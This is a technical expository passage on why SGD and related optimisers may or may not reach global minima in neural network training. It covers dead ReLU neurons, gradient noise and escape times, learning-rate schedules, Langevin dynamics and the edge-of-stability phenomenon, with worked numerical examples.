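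All this applies to the first hidden layer, whose inputs are the fixed training data. In later layers, a neuron that is inactive on all examples can become active again because the layers before it keep changing. But if every neuron in a layer is dead, no gradient passes back through that layer, so the layers before it freeze as well.

### Three dead neurons are enough

Dead neurons do no harm if the remaining ones can fit the data. The theorem therefore assumes that even the full network cannot do so, meaning that its lowest training loss is positive with a probability that tends to one as the network grows. The other assumptions are mild. The network is fully connected with one output and the squared loss, no two training inputs coincide, and the starting weights and biases are independent, with biases that are not vanishingly small compared with the weights. The central inequality is

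P(the run reaches the lowest loss) ≤ P(fewer than three dead neurons at the start) + P(the lowest loss is zero)

where the dead neurons are those in the first hidden layer, and "reaches" includes approaching the lowest loss without ever attaining it.

The number three comes from a construction that uses three ReLU neurons to change the output on one example and no other. For whole-number inputs,

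4 max(0, x − 1.75) + 20 max(0, x − 2.5) − 24 max(0, x − 2.375)

equals 1 at x = 2 and 0 at every other whole number. With many input coordinates, the neurons first project the data onto a direction in which the chosen example doesn't coincide with any other, and such a direction always exists if the inputs are distinct.

If a network with one hidden layer has three dead neurons and a positive loss, giving those neurons new weights can cancel the largest error without changing the outputs on the other training examples. The largest squared error is at least the average, so with n examples this lowers the loss by at least a fraction 1/n. Such a network therefore cannot be optimal, and a run that starts with three dead neurons is stuck with a loss above the minimum. But with 50,000 examples, the argument guarantees a gap of only 0.002% of the loss.

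In deeper networks the spike enters the second layer instead of the output, so its effect is harder to control. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen move one example's signal continuously between the signals of two other examples. The output on that example then passes through every value between the outputs on the other two, so the right weights can set it to any value in that range. They treat separately the cases where this isn't enough, such as a network that gives every example the same output.

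For the scalar neurons above, the chance of having fewer than three dead neurons falls quickly with the width.

| Neurons in the first hidden layer | Average number dead | Chance of fewer than three dead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.75 | 21% |
| 20 | 7.5 | 0.7% |
| 50 | 18.75 | 0.000003% |

Extra neurons make failure more likely here because the best fit needs almost every neuron. They had the opposite effect in the earlier two-weight example because a single good neuron could fit both points.

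The theorem also covers networks that grow only in depth. If all the weights and biases of some layer after the first start out negative, that layer outputs zero, because its inputs are never negative. With l neurons in every hidden layer, this happens to a given layer with probability 2^(−l(l+1)). For l = 2 that is 1 in 64, so a network with 100 hidden layers has such a layer with probability 79%. For l = 10, the probability would reach 50% only at about 10³³ layers. Layers can also end up outputting zero in other ways, so the true probability is higher, but the effect matters mainly for extremely deep, narrow networks.

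An earlier paper, *Non-convergence of stochastic gradient descent in the training of deep neural networks* (2020), estimated the probability that a whole network becomes inactive in this way. It concluded that SGD fails if the number of random restarts doesn't grow fast enough with depth. In the example with two neurons per layer, 20 restarts reduce the chance that every copy starts with an inactive layer from 79% to about 0.9%.

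### The population loss and other flat activations

Jentzen and Riekert (2024), in *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, had already proved a similar theorem for the population loss of networks with one hidden layer. Their main condition is that no choice of weights reproduces the average target exactly. With ReLU, this holds for any target that isn't piecewise linear, such as x². The probability of missing the global minimum again tends to one as the width grows. A single dead neuron is enough to prevent convergence to the global minimum, because any network close enough to the lowest loss uses all its neurons. The theorem allows the standard He initialisation in PyTorch.

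*Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Do, Jentzen and Riekert, 2025) extends the result for the population loss to networks of any depth, to other loss functions and to every activation that is constant on some interval but not everywhere. Besides ReLU, these activations include powers of ReLU and the clipping function, which limits its input to a fixed range.

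This theorem only requires that the average target depends on the input, which any useful learning problem satisfies. It holds even when the lowest possible loss is zero. Do, Jentzen and Riekert cite a proof that SGD reaches the lowest loss with probability one when the average target is constant, so the theorem would be false without this condition.

The conclusion is correspondingly weaker, because the probability of failure is positive for any given network but may be tiny. It tends to one only if the depth grows faster than any exponential of the squared width. The proof uses a layer in which every neuron is dead, which makes the network's output constant. With one hidden layer of the scalar neurons above, the probability that all m neurons are dead is (3/8)^m, or about 1 in 18,000 for ten neurons and less than 10⁻⁴² for a hundred.

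The two theorems by Do and co-authors describe different failures. A network with a dead layer does no better than always predicting the average, but layers hardly ever die at ordinary widths. A few dead neurons are common in the scalar example, but they may increase the loss only negligibly.

### How the data and the biases change the odds

The figure of 3/8 applies only to a neuron with one input between 0 and 1 and a random bias. The table gives the probability that a neuron with standard Gaussian weights is negative for every possible input. For zero biases, the probability also includes neurons whose sum is zero at the origin, since they receive no gradient there either.

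| Range of each input | Bias | 1 input | 2 inputs | 3 inputs | 3,072 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | Random | 0.375 | 0.277 | 0.202 | below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ |
| −1 to 1 | Random | 0.25 | 0.108 | 0.042 | below 10⁻⁴⁹⁰⁰ |
| 0 to 1 | Zero | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | about 10⁻⁹²⁵ |
| −1 to 1 | Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Centring the data around zero makes dead neurons rarer, because the inputs then lie on both sides of the origin. If the biases are also zero, no neuron can be dead at the start, since any weight vector gives a positive sum for some input. The theorem requires random biases, so it does not cover this case.

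The last column corresponds to a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 pixel values. If a neuron counts as dead only when it is negative on every possible image, the theorem is true but irrelevant at this input size, because three dead neurons would require a width of around 10⁸⁰⁰ or more. But real images fill only a tiny part of the cube of possible inputs. A neuron that is negative on all the training images also receives no gradient, and this is much more likely than being negative on the whole cube.

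An idealised dataset illustrates the difference. Suppose that all n inputs have the same length, that every pair is 60 degrees apart, and that there are no biases. A neuron's weighted sum on each input is then a Gaussian number shared by all inputs plus an independent one, with the same variance, specific to that input. All n sums are negative exactly when the negative of the shared number is larger than all n input-specific numbers. Each of these n + 1 numbers is equally likely to be the largest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).

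If 50,000 inputs were all at equal angles to one another, a layer of 512 neurons would have 0.01 dead neurons on average. The layer would need more than about 134,000 neurons before three or more dead ones became more likely than not. Real images can't all be at equal angles, since that would take 50,000 coordinates. At that width there are also more neurons than examples, so the remaining neurons can fit the data perfectly, and the assumption that the lowest loss is positive fails.

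In ResNet-18, batch normalisation subtracts each channel's mini-batch average before the ReLU, so at the start of training every channel that varies at all is positive somewhere. Training can still make a channel negative everywhere, because the network also learns a shift for each channel.

### Why the convergence theorems still hold

The convergence theorems for very wide networks assume far more neurons than examples, so that a perfect fit with zero training loss exists. The second term on the right of Do, Hannibal and Jentzen's inequality is then 1, and the bound gives no information. Jentzen and Riekert cite the proofs that SGD succeeds with high probability in over-parameterised settings and state that their own assumption excludes those settings.

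The convergence theorems also take a different limit, in which the dataset is fixed and the width grows. For a fixed dataset, the lowest possible loss is zero once the first layer is wide enough. The non-convergence theorem for the training loss can therefore apply to ever wider networks only if the dataset grows with them, which the theorem allows.

Dead neurons don't invalidate the convergence proofs. In Du and colleagues' theorem, a neuron whose pre-activation is negative on all examples adds nothing to the neural tangent kernel, but the kernel is an average over all neurons, and its smallest eigenvalue stays positive because enough of the others are active.

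The positive-probability theorem of Do, Jentzen and Riekert also covers targets that a network can represent exactly, so it overlaps with the convergence theorems. The results don't conflict, because the convergence theorems guarantee success only with high probability.

Chizat and Bach's result looks harder to reconcile with Jentzen and Riekert's, because it doesn't require a perfect fit and the loss still tends to the lowest value that networks of any width can reach. Jentzen and Riekert prove that a finite network almost always ends training with a loss above the lowest possible at its own width. Both results can be true if this gap shrinks to zero as the width grows.

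Neither of the two comparison runs satisfies the conditions of the high-probability theorems. The ResNet-18 has enough weights to fit its training images. Pythia cannot fit its training text, so its lowest loss is positive, but it is a transformer with GELU activations and a cross-entropy loss. For problems between these extremes, Do, Jentzen and Riekert note that it isn't yet clear how to check whether a network can represent a given target exactly.

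### Good points that are not optimal

All three papers on SGD and Adam include the same caveat. Do, Hannibal and Jentzen stress that their theorem doesn't imply that training fails. The theorem rules out reaching the global minimum, but SGD may well succeed by settling at a loss not too far above it.

A ReLU network that misses the global minimum can still have a very small loss. For example, let the target be x² for inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1, and let the loss be half the squared error. A ReLU network of this kind computes a function made of connected straight pieces, and with N pieces its lowest possible loss is 1/(360N⁴). A network with m neurons can produce m pieces but never more than m + 1. With 100 neurons, the lowest loss is about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. If 38 of them start dead, close to the average for this case, the other 62 can reach about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ at best. That is about seven times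 the global minimum, but always predicting the average would give a loss of 0.044, more than 200 million times higher than the loss the 62 neurons can reach.

SGD may not get near the best loss available to the neurons that don't start dead. Jentzen and Riekert show that the loss has local minima at many different values. Any local minimum of a small ReLU network becomes a local minimum of a larger one if the added neurons are dead, because the larger network then computes the same function and small parameter changes can't reactivate the dead neurons. In the x² example, the 100-neuron network therefore has local minima at the best loss of every smaller network, starting from 0.044 with no neurons in use. The number of neurons that start dead determines only the lowest of these losses that a run can reach.

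Ibragimov, Jentzen and Riekert (2022), in *Convergence to good non-optimal critical points in the training of neural networks*, proved that training avoids the bad rungs in a simplified case. The network has one input, one hidden layer of m clipping neurons and one output, and gradient flow trains only the biases. The target must be strictly increasing and made of polynomial pieces. From a single random start, with probability at least 1 − c·m^(−κ), the loss at every time t is at most

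c·m^(−κ) + C/t

where c and κ are positive constants and C depends on the random start. Wide networks trained for long enough therefore come as close to zero loss as desired, although the loss still has many local minima that are not global.

With the special initialisation, the input weights are so large that each neuron is almost a vertical step, and the output weights are small and positive. The network is therefore a rising staircase, and training the biases moves the steps left and right. For inputs between 0 and 1, only about a quarter of the steps start inside the interval, and the rest are dead because they are constant on all inputs. With 10,000 neurons and a typical choice of scaling, the 2,500 steps inside the interval are about 0.0005 high on average. They add up to a total rise of about 1.3, which is enough for a fairly close fit to a target that rises from 0 to 1. This is why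 the theorem can hold even when a large majority of neurons are dead.

For ReLU neurons, Ibragimov and colleagues prove a similar but more restrictive result. The target must start at zero and rise ever more steeply, as x² does from 0 to 1. Neither proof covers training the weights, and both use gradient flow, so their setting differs greatly from ordinary SGD.

Ibragimov and colleagues therefore also ran simulations that trained all the parameters of ReLU networks, using SGD for networks with one to three hidden layers and Adam for networks with two, with both He and Xavier initialisation. They report that, with high probability, training passed all the bad local minima and ended with a loss very close to the optimum but not optimal. They expect the same mechanism to explain success in larger networks. The simulations support this account for small networks, though a finite run can't easily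 distinguish a loss that has settled just above the minimum from one that is still falling very slowly.

### Do GELU networks escape?

The proofs depend on the activation being exactly constant on some interval. They don't cover analytic activations such as GELU and tanh, which have no such interval, or leaky ReLU, which replaces the flat half of ReLU with a slight slope. With any of these, a neuron in the first layer generally receives some gradient, however small.

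Smooth activations don't guarantee that training reaches the global minimum. Do, Jentzen and Riekert cite results showing that local minima above the global one also occur with the sigmoid and softplus. GELU networks can also miss the global minimum because their weights diverge, as Kranz and colleagues found for polynomial targets.

A GELU neuron can also be effectively dead. When its weighted sum is −5, the slope of GELU is about −0.000007, so under plain SGD the neuron needs around 140,000 steps, more than the whole ResNet-18 run, to move as far as a fully active neuron moves in one. Below about −15, the slope is so small that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero, which makes GELU effectively flat there. At −5, Adam can revive the neuron much sooner than plain SGD, because it scales each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's gradients. Adam can't do this for a dead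 ReLU neuron, because its gradients are exactly zero.

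## Gradient noise and the time needed to leave a poor minimum

ReLU networks have local minima at many loss values, and gradient descent without noise stays in one once it settles there. SGD's noisy steps sometimes increase the loss, and many practitioners credit this noise for SGD's success. How much the noise helps depends on its size near a minimum and on how long SGD takes to escape.

### Hovering around a minimum

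Near a minimum with curvature h, the loss exceeds its lowest value by about ½hw², where w is the distance from the minimum. Suppose that every gradient carries independent noise with mean zero and variance σ². An SGD step is then

wₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh) wₜ − η × noise

The noise is independent of wₜ, so the variances add:

Vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηh)² Vₜ + η²σ²

The variance stops changing when both sides are equal, which gives

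V = ησ²/(h(2 − ηh))

For h = σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, this gives the variance of 0.053 mentioned earlier. SGD then stays at a typical distance of 0.23 from the minimum, and the loss averages 0.026 above its lowest value. Bach points out that on a quadratic loss the average position follows full-batch gradient descent exactly. From a starting distance of 10, the average position comes within 0.23 of the minimum after 36 steps, and further training at the same step size brings no improvement. Halving η roughly halves V but doubles the number of steps needed for the effect of the starting point to fade. Averaging the gradient over b independent examples divides σ² by b.

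### Noise that fades with the loss

Assuming a constant σ² is wrong for a network that can fit every example. Suppose there are two examples whose losses both have their minimum at w = 0, one with curvature 0.5 and the other with 1.5. The average curvature is 1, as before. With η = 0.1 and one example per step, each step multiplies w by 0.95 or 0.85, so the expected squared distance shrinks by a factor of 0.8125. After 100 steps it is a billionth of its starting value. With constant noise, it would have settled at 0.053.

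Ma, Bassily and Belkin (2017), in *The Power of Interpolation*, proved this for all smooth, strongly convex losses, meaning those whose curvature is at least some positive μ in every direction. If an example's loss is never negative and is β₁-smooth, its squared gradient is at most 2β₁ times its loss, because otherwise a step of size 1/β₁ would push the loss below zero. When every example's loss goes to zero, so do all the mini-batch gradients. If the average loss is β-smooth, SGD with mini-batches of b examples can use the constant step

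η = b/(β₁ + β(b − 1))

and the expected squared distance to the solution then falls by at least a factor 1 − ημ per step. The formula also shows how much larger batches help. The table takes β₁ = 100β and compares each batch size with b = 1.

| Batch size b | Progress per step | Progress per example processed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 50 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 0.09 |
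| 50,000 | 99.8 | 0.002 |

A mini-batch step is almost as good as a full-batch step once the batch exceeds about β₁/β + 1 examples, which Ma and colleagues call the critical batch size. On their real datasets this size was typically several orders of magnitude below n, so SGD needed at least 1,000 times less computation than full-batch descent. In this theory, SGD's advantage is that each step takes little computation, and interpolation removes the disadvantage of gradient noise.

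*On exponential convergence of SGD in non-convex over-parametrized learning* (Bassily, Belkin and Ma, 2018) proves exponential convergence for non-convex losses that satisfy the PL inequality, by much the same argument as the one given earlier for very wide networks. The theorem uses a constant step size proportional to the PL constant. With b = 1, β = β₁ = 1 and a PL constant of 0.01, it allows η = 0.01 and guarantees that the expected loss falls tenfold every 46,000 steps. Full-batch descent with η = 1 needs 460 steps for the same reduction.

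Bassily and colleagues left open whether SGD needs such small steps. *Fast and Faster Convergence of SGD for Over-Parameterized Models* (2018) removes the dependence on the PL constant under the extra condition that the mean squared gradient of single examples is at most a fixed multiple of the squared full gradient. The gap between SGD and full-batch descent also looks much smaller in practice. In *Aiming towards the minimizers* (2023), SGD converged about as fast per step as full-batch descent on the MNIST handwritten-digit dataset, even with small batches, when both used η = 0.1. The ranges of workable step sizes differed by a factor of 20.

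These bounds are on the expected loss, which can be low even if a few runs go very badly. Galli, Parletta and Paudice (2026), in *Taming the Tails of Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Interpolation Regime*, prove a bound that SGD's loss exceeds with probability at most δ. For strongly convex losses, the bound after t steps is of order δ^(−p) × e^(−cpt), for any p between 0 and 1 and some constant c. If δ is one in a million, p = 1 gives the full exponential rate but multiplies the bound by a million. Taking p = ½ reduces that factor to 1,000 but halves the rate. They also prove that this slowdown is essentially unavoidable.

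### The cost of climbing out

With small steps and constant Gaussian noise, the weights around a minimum have a Gaussian distribution with variance of about ησ²/(2h). Its density is proportional to exp(−2F/(ησ²)), where F is the height of the loss above the minimum. To leave a valley, SGD has to reach the ridge around it, at some height ΔF. It spends only a fraction of about exp(−2ΔF/(ησ²)) of its time that high, which suggests that the escape time grows roughly as the inverse, exp(2ΔF/(ησ²)).

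For example, the loss (w² − 1)² + 0.3w has a poor minimum at w = 0.96 with loss 0.29 and a global minimum at w = −1.04 with loss −0.31. The ridge between them has loss 1.01, so SGD has to climb 0.72 to leave the poor minimum. With σ² = 10, the exponential factor in the waiting time is as follows.

| Step size η | exp(2ΔF/(ησ²)) |
|---|---|
| 0.015 | 14,000 |
| 0.01 | 1.7 million |
| 0.005 | 2.9 trillion |
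| 0.004 | 3.7 × 10¹⁵ |

Returning requires a climb of 1.32, for which the factor is about 270 billion at η = 0.01. SGD therefore eventually spends nearly all its time in the better valley, but it may take a very long time to get there.

Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, turned this reasoning into a theorem for losses with any number of valleys. For a start x, they define an energy E(x) from the loss and the noise. For any ε > 0 and all small enough step sizes, the expected number of steps τ to get close to a global minimum satisfies

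exp((E(x) − ε)/η) ≤ E[τ] ≤ exp((E(x) + ε)/η)

The lower bound also requires the valley around the global minimum to be wide or steep enough. The two bounds determine the exponent but not the remaining factor, which grows more slowly as η shrinks.

To compute the energy, they model SGD as moving on a graph whose nodes are the stationary points. A downhill move has weight zero, and a climb of ΔF has weight 2ΔF/σ² if the noise is Gaussian. Their main example is a function of two parameters with three valleys in a row and the global minimum at one end. SGD starts in the middle valley, one ridge away from the global minimum. But it sometimes jumps into the valley at the other end, which is deeper than the middle one, and then has to climb out. These detours are rare but long enough to dominate the average. The expected time therefore depends on the hardest trap SGD may have to escape, even when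 an easier route exists.

SGD was run 500 times at each of several step sizes η. The logarithm of the average arrival time grew in proportion to 1/η, and a line with the predicted slope fitted the data with an R² of 0.97. The times fell into two clusters, which roughly matched the direct route and the detour, so many runs were much faster than the average. *Distribution of hitting times for dissipative random dynamical systems* (2026) studies the related question of how likely SGD is to arrive within a given time.

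Noise does not always favour the global minimum. *How long until SGD finds the global minimum of a non-convex function?* (Malick, 2026) describes an earlier result by Azizian, Malick and their co-authors. In the long run, SGD concentrates where the energy is lowest, which may not be where the loss is lowest, because the noise can vary from place to place. Suppose the noise variance in the double well is 10 in the good valley and 5 in the poor one. The energy barrier to leaving is then 0.26/η for the good valley and 0.29/η for the poor one, so with small steps SGD spends most of its time in the poor valley.

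If the loss has no spurious local minima, the energy is zero from every start and the expected time does not grow exponentially in 1/η. For example, deep linear networks with the squared loss have no such minima, though they fail other conditions of the theorem.

The theorem is hard to apply to real networks because it assumes noise with some variance in every direction. Without batch normalisation, a mini-batch gradient is an average of gradients drawn from the n training examples, so its noise covers at most n − 1 directions, far fewer than the number of weights in an over-parameterised network. The noise also disappears at a perfect fit, a case Azizian and colleagues leave to future work.

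Gradient noise that fades as the fit improves might help SGD. At a poor minimum, the gradients of individual examples usually still differ, so some noise remains and SGD can leave. At a perfect fit, the noise is zero and SGD can stay there permanently. However, this noise does not revive dead ReLU neurons.

### Lowering the step size during the run

The exponential bound applies only to a fixed step size, but most training runs use one that decreases over time. *Learning Rate Decay Can Exponentially Accelerate SGD for Global Optimization* (Ozgul, Herman and colleagues, 2026) proved that decreasing the step size can exponentially speed up SGD's search for a global minimum.

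One test loss sums d copies of the double well, one for each weight. Gradient noise keeps each weight moving around its minimum, which raises the loss by about ησ²/4 per weight. With 100 weights and σ² = 10, keeping the total increase below 1 requires a step size η below about 0.004. At η = 0.004, a weight that starts in the wrong valley stays there for around 10¹⁵ steps or more.

A run can instead start at η = 0.015, where crossings are over a hundred billion times faster. After enough steps, each weight is in the wrong valley less than 0.1% of the time. Lowering the step size slowly then traps nearly all the weights in the right valley and reduces the hovering.

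Ozgul and colleagues prove a theorem for losses that are sums of functions of small, separate blocks of weights, possibly after a rotation. Under some further conditions, SGD with Gaussian noise and a linearly decreasing step size gets within ε of the lowest loss with probability at least 2/3, in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε. On some of these losses, SGD with any fixed step size small enough to reach that accuracy needs a number of steps exponential in d.

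In the simulations, which started near the poor minimum, the median run with a falling step size took 3.2 million steps for 100 double wells and 8.0 million for 400. Linking neighbouring weights, which breaks the separation that the theorem assumes, raised the median only from about 19,000 steps to 53,000. The simulations used ten runs per setting on artificial functions. The weights of a neural network interact far more strongly, and NP-hardness rules out a schedule that works for every loss.

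The step size also decreased during Geiping and colleagues' ResNet-18 run, so the fixed-step lower bound doesn't apply to it, but neither does the polynomial guarantee.

### Langevin dynamics

Langevin dynamics is gradient flow with Gaussian noise added at every moment:

dw = −∇F dt + √(2τ) dB

Here B is Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, and from here on τ is the temperature, which sets the strength of the noise. SGD with small steps and constant Gaussian noise behaves roughly like Langevin dynamics at temperature ησ²/2. If F grows fast enough for large weights, the density of the weights is proportional to exp(−F/τ) in the long run. Standard proofs bound the time to reach this distribution, which can grow exponentially as τ falls, for the same reason as in the double well.

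*Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by bounding the loss during the run, whether or not the distribution of the weights has settled. It adds a pull on the weights towards zero, with a strength that depends on the temperature. If there were no training loss, this pull would exactly balance the noise, and the weights would keep their initial Gaussian distribution.

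By a version of the second law of thermodynamics for random processes of this kind, the distribution of the weights can never move further from its long-run limit, under a suitable measure of distance. The long-run density is the initial density multiplied by exp(−F/τ) and rescaled, so there is also a limit on how far the distribution can move from its start. This leads to what Tsipory and colleagues call a change-of-measure inequality, which bounds averages at any later time by averages at initialisation. It implies that an event with probability p at initialisation has probability at most about C × p^(cτ) at any later time, where C and c are constants that depend on the starting loss.

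The event that matters is that the smallest eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel is too small for the loss to keep falling. At the start, this has a probability of at most about exp(−m/(n ln n)), apart from constants. Raising that to the power τ still leaves a small number if

m > n/τ, up to constants and logarithms.

The weights can move far from their starting values, as long as they don't reach regions that were extremely unlikely at the start. For example, with τ = 1/50,000 and C = c = 1, an event with an initial probability of e^(−1,000,000) has a later probability of at most two in a billion.

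The expected loss then falls exponentially, at a rate that doesn't depend on the temperature, until it reaches a floor caused by the persistent noise. With ordinary scaling of the weights, the floor is of order nτ for one hidden layer and n²τ for deeper networks, plus a term that vanishes when the network is wide enough. A low floor therefore requires a low temperature, which in turn requires a wide network. The table gives the orders of magnitude for n = 50,000 and a floor of 0.1.

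| Network | Temperature needed | Width needed |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 0.1/n = 2 × 10⁻⁶ | n²/0.1 = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ |
| Several hidden layers | 0.1/n² = 4 × 10⁻¹¹ | n³/0.1 = 1.25 × 10¹⁵ |

These widths are larger than the best ones for noiseless training of similar networks, which Tsipory and colleagues give as n^(5/3) for one hidden layer and n² for several. The theorem also assumes a single output, the squared loss and smooth activations. The activation in the last hidden layer must be bounded, so GELU is allowed only in the earlier layers.

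The temperature can't be much higher than 1/n in any theorem this general. An earlier result shows that at much higher temperatures, the training loss and the population loss nearly agree when n is large. If training at those temperatures also reached a low loss on random labels, the network could predict random labels on new examples, which is impossible.

For networks with one hidden layer, Tsipory and colleagues also show that if the noisy dynamics run for a fixed time and the noise is then switched off, gradient flow reaches zero loss with probability close to 1 for suitable widths and temperatures.

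Tsipory and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer at temperatures of 1/(10n), 1/(50n) and 1/(100n), and also without noise. The loss levelled off at a height proportional to the temperature, as predicted. To test for lazy training, they compared the gradients of the network's outputs with their values at the start. With noise, these gradients changed direction substantially, and a linear approximation around the start didn't fully capture the dynamics, which means the network had left the lazy regime. But random motion also changes the gradients, so the change isn't evidence that the network learned useful features. Tsipory and colleagues leave the link between noise and feature learning to future work.

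### How much does Langevin noise resemble mini-batch noise?

Unlike Langevin noise, mini-batch noise varies in strength with direction and from point to point. *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?* (2026) measured the noise in ResNet-50, a 50-layer image classifier, at increasing distances from its random starting weights. The variance was a constant plus a term that grew as a power of the distance, with exponent 1.25 on CIFAR-10, 1.19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.96 on ImageNet. The measurements followed random directions, so the noise along a real training path may behave differently, especially near a perfect fit to the training data.

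Oberweis and Cayci (2025), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics in the Lazy Training Regime*, use a more realistic model, in which the noise has the covariance of mini-batch sampling and vanishes when the network fits the data perfectly. The expected loss then converges to its minimum exponentially fast. However, their proof holds only while the weights stay near their initial values, which they guarantee with high probability by scaling up the network's output. No theorem yet covers realistic noise when the weights move far from their initial values.

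The difference between the two kinds of noise matters in practice. Geiping and colleagues added noise to full-batch gradients on CIFAR-10, keeping the other settings from their SGD run. Test accuracy fell from 75.42% to 61.41% with simple random noise and rose to 79.25% with noise proportional to the gradient, which was still far below SGD. They report only one strength for each kind of noise, so other strengths might work better.

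### Is the noise needed at all?

Geiping and colleagues eventually matched SGD's accuracy with full-batch descent, as described earlier. The table shows what each change to the training procedure added.

| Training of ResNet-18 | Steps | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full-batch, same settings as SGD | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer, with a gentler step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Also capping the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
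| Also penalising gradients and doubling the step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Same, with the penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |
| SGD | 117,000 | 95.70% |

With the cap in place, the training loss was similar to that of SGD, so the noise was unnecessary for reaching a low training loss on this task. The penalty closed the remaining gap, which was in test accuracy. It imitates a side effect of SGD's finite steps, which on average act as if the loss included an extra term, η/4 times the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradients.

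Random image flips and crops still added noise. Geiping and colleagues replaced them with ten fixed, altered copies of every image, so nothing in training was random after the start. Full-batch descent reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same copies. The recipe also worked on other architectures. It raised a ResNet-50 from 55.03% with plain full-batch descent to 96.06%, slightly above SGD's 95.65%.

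In two smaller experiments, full-batch descent fitted the training data as well as mini-batches did. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) trained networks on coloured handwritten digits, where the colour offers a misleading shortcut. Full-batch descent and mini-batches of 128 both reached 100% training accuracy and a training loss near zero. Test accuracy was 97.10% for full-batch descent and 98.06% for mini-batches. On a benchmark with 256 training examples in *Learning with Boolean threshold functions* (2026), the full batch and batches as small as 16 all fitted the training set perfectly, and mini-batches didn't materially improve accuracy on new examples.

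All these networks could fit their training data, so the gradient noise could fade. The noise does not fade when a model makes a single pass over text it can't memorise. A full-batch comparison is also impractical in that setting, because one full-batch step for Pythia would need about as much computation as the entire training run.

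## Step sizes larger than the theorems allow

The descent inequality implies that full-batch descent lowers the loss at every step as long as η is below 2/β. Most convergence proofs for finite steps rely on some form of this condition. Measurements show that full-batch training of ordinary networks usually violates the condition but still succeeds.

### Why gradient descent is unstable above 2/η

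On the loss F = ½hw², which has curvature h everywhere, each step of gradient descent multiplies w by 1 − ηh. If h is between 0 and 2/η, this factor lies between −1 and 1, and w shrinks towards the minimum. If h is above 2/η, the factor is below −1, so w changes sign at every step and grows. The table uses η = 0.1, which gives a threshold of 20, and starts from w = 0.01.

| Curvature h | Factor per step | Size of w after 50 steps |
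|---|---|---|
| 19 | −0.9 | 0.00005 |
| 20 | −1 | 0.01 |
| 21 | −1.1 | 1.2 |
| 25 | −1.5 | 6 million |

On a quadratic loss, gradient descent acts separately along each eigenvector of the Hessian, so whether it diverges at a given step size η depends on the largest eigenvalue, called the sharpness. Since β bounds the sharpness everywhere, η < 2/β rules out this instability. A proof only needs the sharpness to stay below 2/η along the path the weights take. The theorems for very wide networks guarantee this by showing that the weights stay near their starting values, and Wang's theorem does so by bounding the curvature over a large ball.

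In the two-weight network without its ReLU, F = 1.25(vw − 2)², and the sharpness at a global minimum is 2.5(v² + w²). With η = 0.1, gradient descent can settle only at minima where v² + w² is at most 8. With η above 0.2, it can't settle at any global minimum, because even the flattest has sharpness 10.

### The sharpness climbs to the threshold

*Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Kaur and colleagues, 2021) tracks the sharpness during full-batch training. The first network had two hidden layers of 200 tanh neurons each and was trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. With a small step size of 2/600, the sharpness rose through almost the whole run but never reached 600. The paper calls this rise progressive sharpening.

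With η = 0.01, the sharpness reached 2/η = 200 partway through training. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction in growing swings, as they would on a quadratic. About 215 steps later, the swings were large enough to make the loss jump. On a quadratic the run would have diverged, but here the loss soon started falling again. For the rest of training, the sharpness stayed at or just above 200, and the loss fluctuated from step to step but fell over longer spans. Cohen and colleagues named this regime the edge of stability.

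In another run they cut the step size from 2/200 to 2/300 at step 6,000. The sharpness immediately began to rise again and stopped at the new threshold, so the larger step size had evidently been holding it down.

They found the same behaviour in eleven fully connected and convolutional networks with various activations, under both squared loss and cross-entropy. It also appeared in a transformer trained on Wikipedia text, in deep linear networks and in networks with batch normalisation. They tested a ResNet and two versions of VGG on the full CIFAR-10 training set. The table compares two ways of training the VGG with batch normalisation to 99% accuracy.

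| | Step size | Threshold 2/η | Steps needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable throughout | below 0.0009 | above 2,228 | at least 16,622 |
| At the edge of stability | 0.16 | 12.5 | 329 |

The first row comes from an accurate simulation of gradient flow, along which the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. A step size small enough to satisfy the usual theorems for the whole run would therefore make training at least 50 times longer. Cohen and colleagues also tried setting each step size to 1 divided by the current sharpness, as is often recommended. This did much worse than keeping the step size at 1 divided by the initial sharpness, even though the fixed step size often raised the loss.

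The pattern has exceptions. With cross-entropy, the sharpness usually drops near the end of training, because the curvature of this loss vanishes as the network becomes confident. Sharpness grows much less in shallow or very wide networks and on easy datasets, so a stable step size can be reasonable in these cases. This agrees with the theory of lazy training, in which the Hessian hardly changes, but it also means that the theorems for very wide networks don't cover the regime in which ordinary networks train. The standard guarantee under (L0, L1)-smoothness doesn't cover that regime either, because it also implies that the loss falls at every step.

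### How the swings reduce the sharpness

Gradient descent can also recover from instability in the two-weight example. With η = 0.1, it starts at v = 3 and w = 0.7, close to a global minimum with sharpness 23.5. The last column gives the sharpness of the minimum that gradient flow would reach from the current weights.

| Step | v | w | Loss | Sharpness of the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0.70 | 0.013 | 23.5 |
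| 5 | 2.94 | 0.53 | 0.25 | 23.2 |
| 11 | 2.53 | 0.31 | 1.82 | 18.6 |
| 18 | 2.43 | 0.85 | 0.007 | 16.4 |

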